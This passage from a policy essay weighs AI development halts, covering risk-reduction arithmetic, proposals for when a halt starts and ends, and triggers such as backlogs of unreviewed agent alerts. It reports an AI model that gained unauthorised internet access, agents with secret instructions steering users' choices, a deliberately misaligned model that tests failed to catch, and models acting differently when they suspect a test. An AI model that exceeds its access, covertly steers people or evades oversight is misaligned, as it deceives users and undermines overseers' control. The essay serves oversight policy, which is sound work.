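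The share of risk removed, *r*, is the easiest number to overlook. It can be negative, because an American halt would increase the danger if it moved the work to less careful developers. With *r* at −0.05 and *p* at 10%, the country would lose half a year of output to the halt itself and an expected further half a year to the added risk. No value of *p* could justify such a halt, and the more dangerous AI was, the more harm the halt would do.

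Now suppose that a halt would remove 40% of the risk if China joined and add 10% if it didn't. If the chance of China joining is 60%, the average reduction in risk is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2, as in the original example. If the chance is 20%, the average reduction is zero. Evidence about China's intentions could therefore matter as much as evidence about the models, though there is far less of it.

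### What should start a halt, and what should end it

People who want a halt disagree about when it should begin and what would let work resume.

| Proposal | Starts | Ends | Who decides that it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | When the bill becomes law | When a new department has its staff and rules | The administration |
| The data-centre moratorium | When the bill becomes law | When Congress has passed further laws | Congress |
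| The Superintelligence Statement | At once | With broad scientific agreement and public support | Scientists and the public |
| Barnett and Scher's halt | When governments decide to use their "Off Switch" | With justified confidence that work can resume safely | AI researchers |
| Finke's moratorium | When governments agree to it | After a fixed term | The member countries, in advance |
| OpenAI's September pause | After a model gained unauthorised internet access | When OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs | OpenAI |

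If a halt takes effect as soon as a bill passes, with no further evidence required, its supporters have to convince people beforehand that it is needed. A halt triggered by a measurable event might be easier to agree on, because people who expect no danger also expect the halt never to begin.

Measurement is the difficult part. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and the company told investors in early November that it might soon reach that threshold. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the policy with her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, and a company in that position can always find a reason to wait.

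Chan and colleagues suggest that governments monitor how much research AI does and how quickly algorithms become more efficient, though they admit that the start of an intelligence explosion is hard to define. Pistillo and colleagues would monitor the backlog of alerts about AI agents' actions that are waiting for human review. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and a lab kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A growing backlog could be a reason for officials to consider an emergency order. Two bills would create emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the secretary of homeland security.

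Review times are easy to measure and to manipulate. A lab could let AI agents clear the alerts, which would improve its figures while weakening human control. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore make labs report those cases separately. Governments could also abuse a trigger, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed one might let a government slow every company except one it favours.

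The conditions for ending a halt that are easy to check, such as a fully staffed department or an expired term, prove little about safety. The condition of "justified confidence" is about safety, but two experts could look at the same model and disagree about whether it had been met. Requiring a person to approve each important decision wouldn't resolve such disagreements. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

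A blind test would be more convincing. Evaluators could receive a mix of ordinary models and models deliberately trained to misbehave, and work would resume only if they could tell which were which. At present they would probably fail. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests couldn't distinguish Anthropic's commercial models from "Hacker-Opus", a model the company's researchers had made misaligned on purpose.

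Regulators could test the reviewers as well, by planting flaws in the AI's work and counting how many the reviewers miss. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. The results would probably overstate how well the reviewers normally perform, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.
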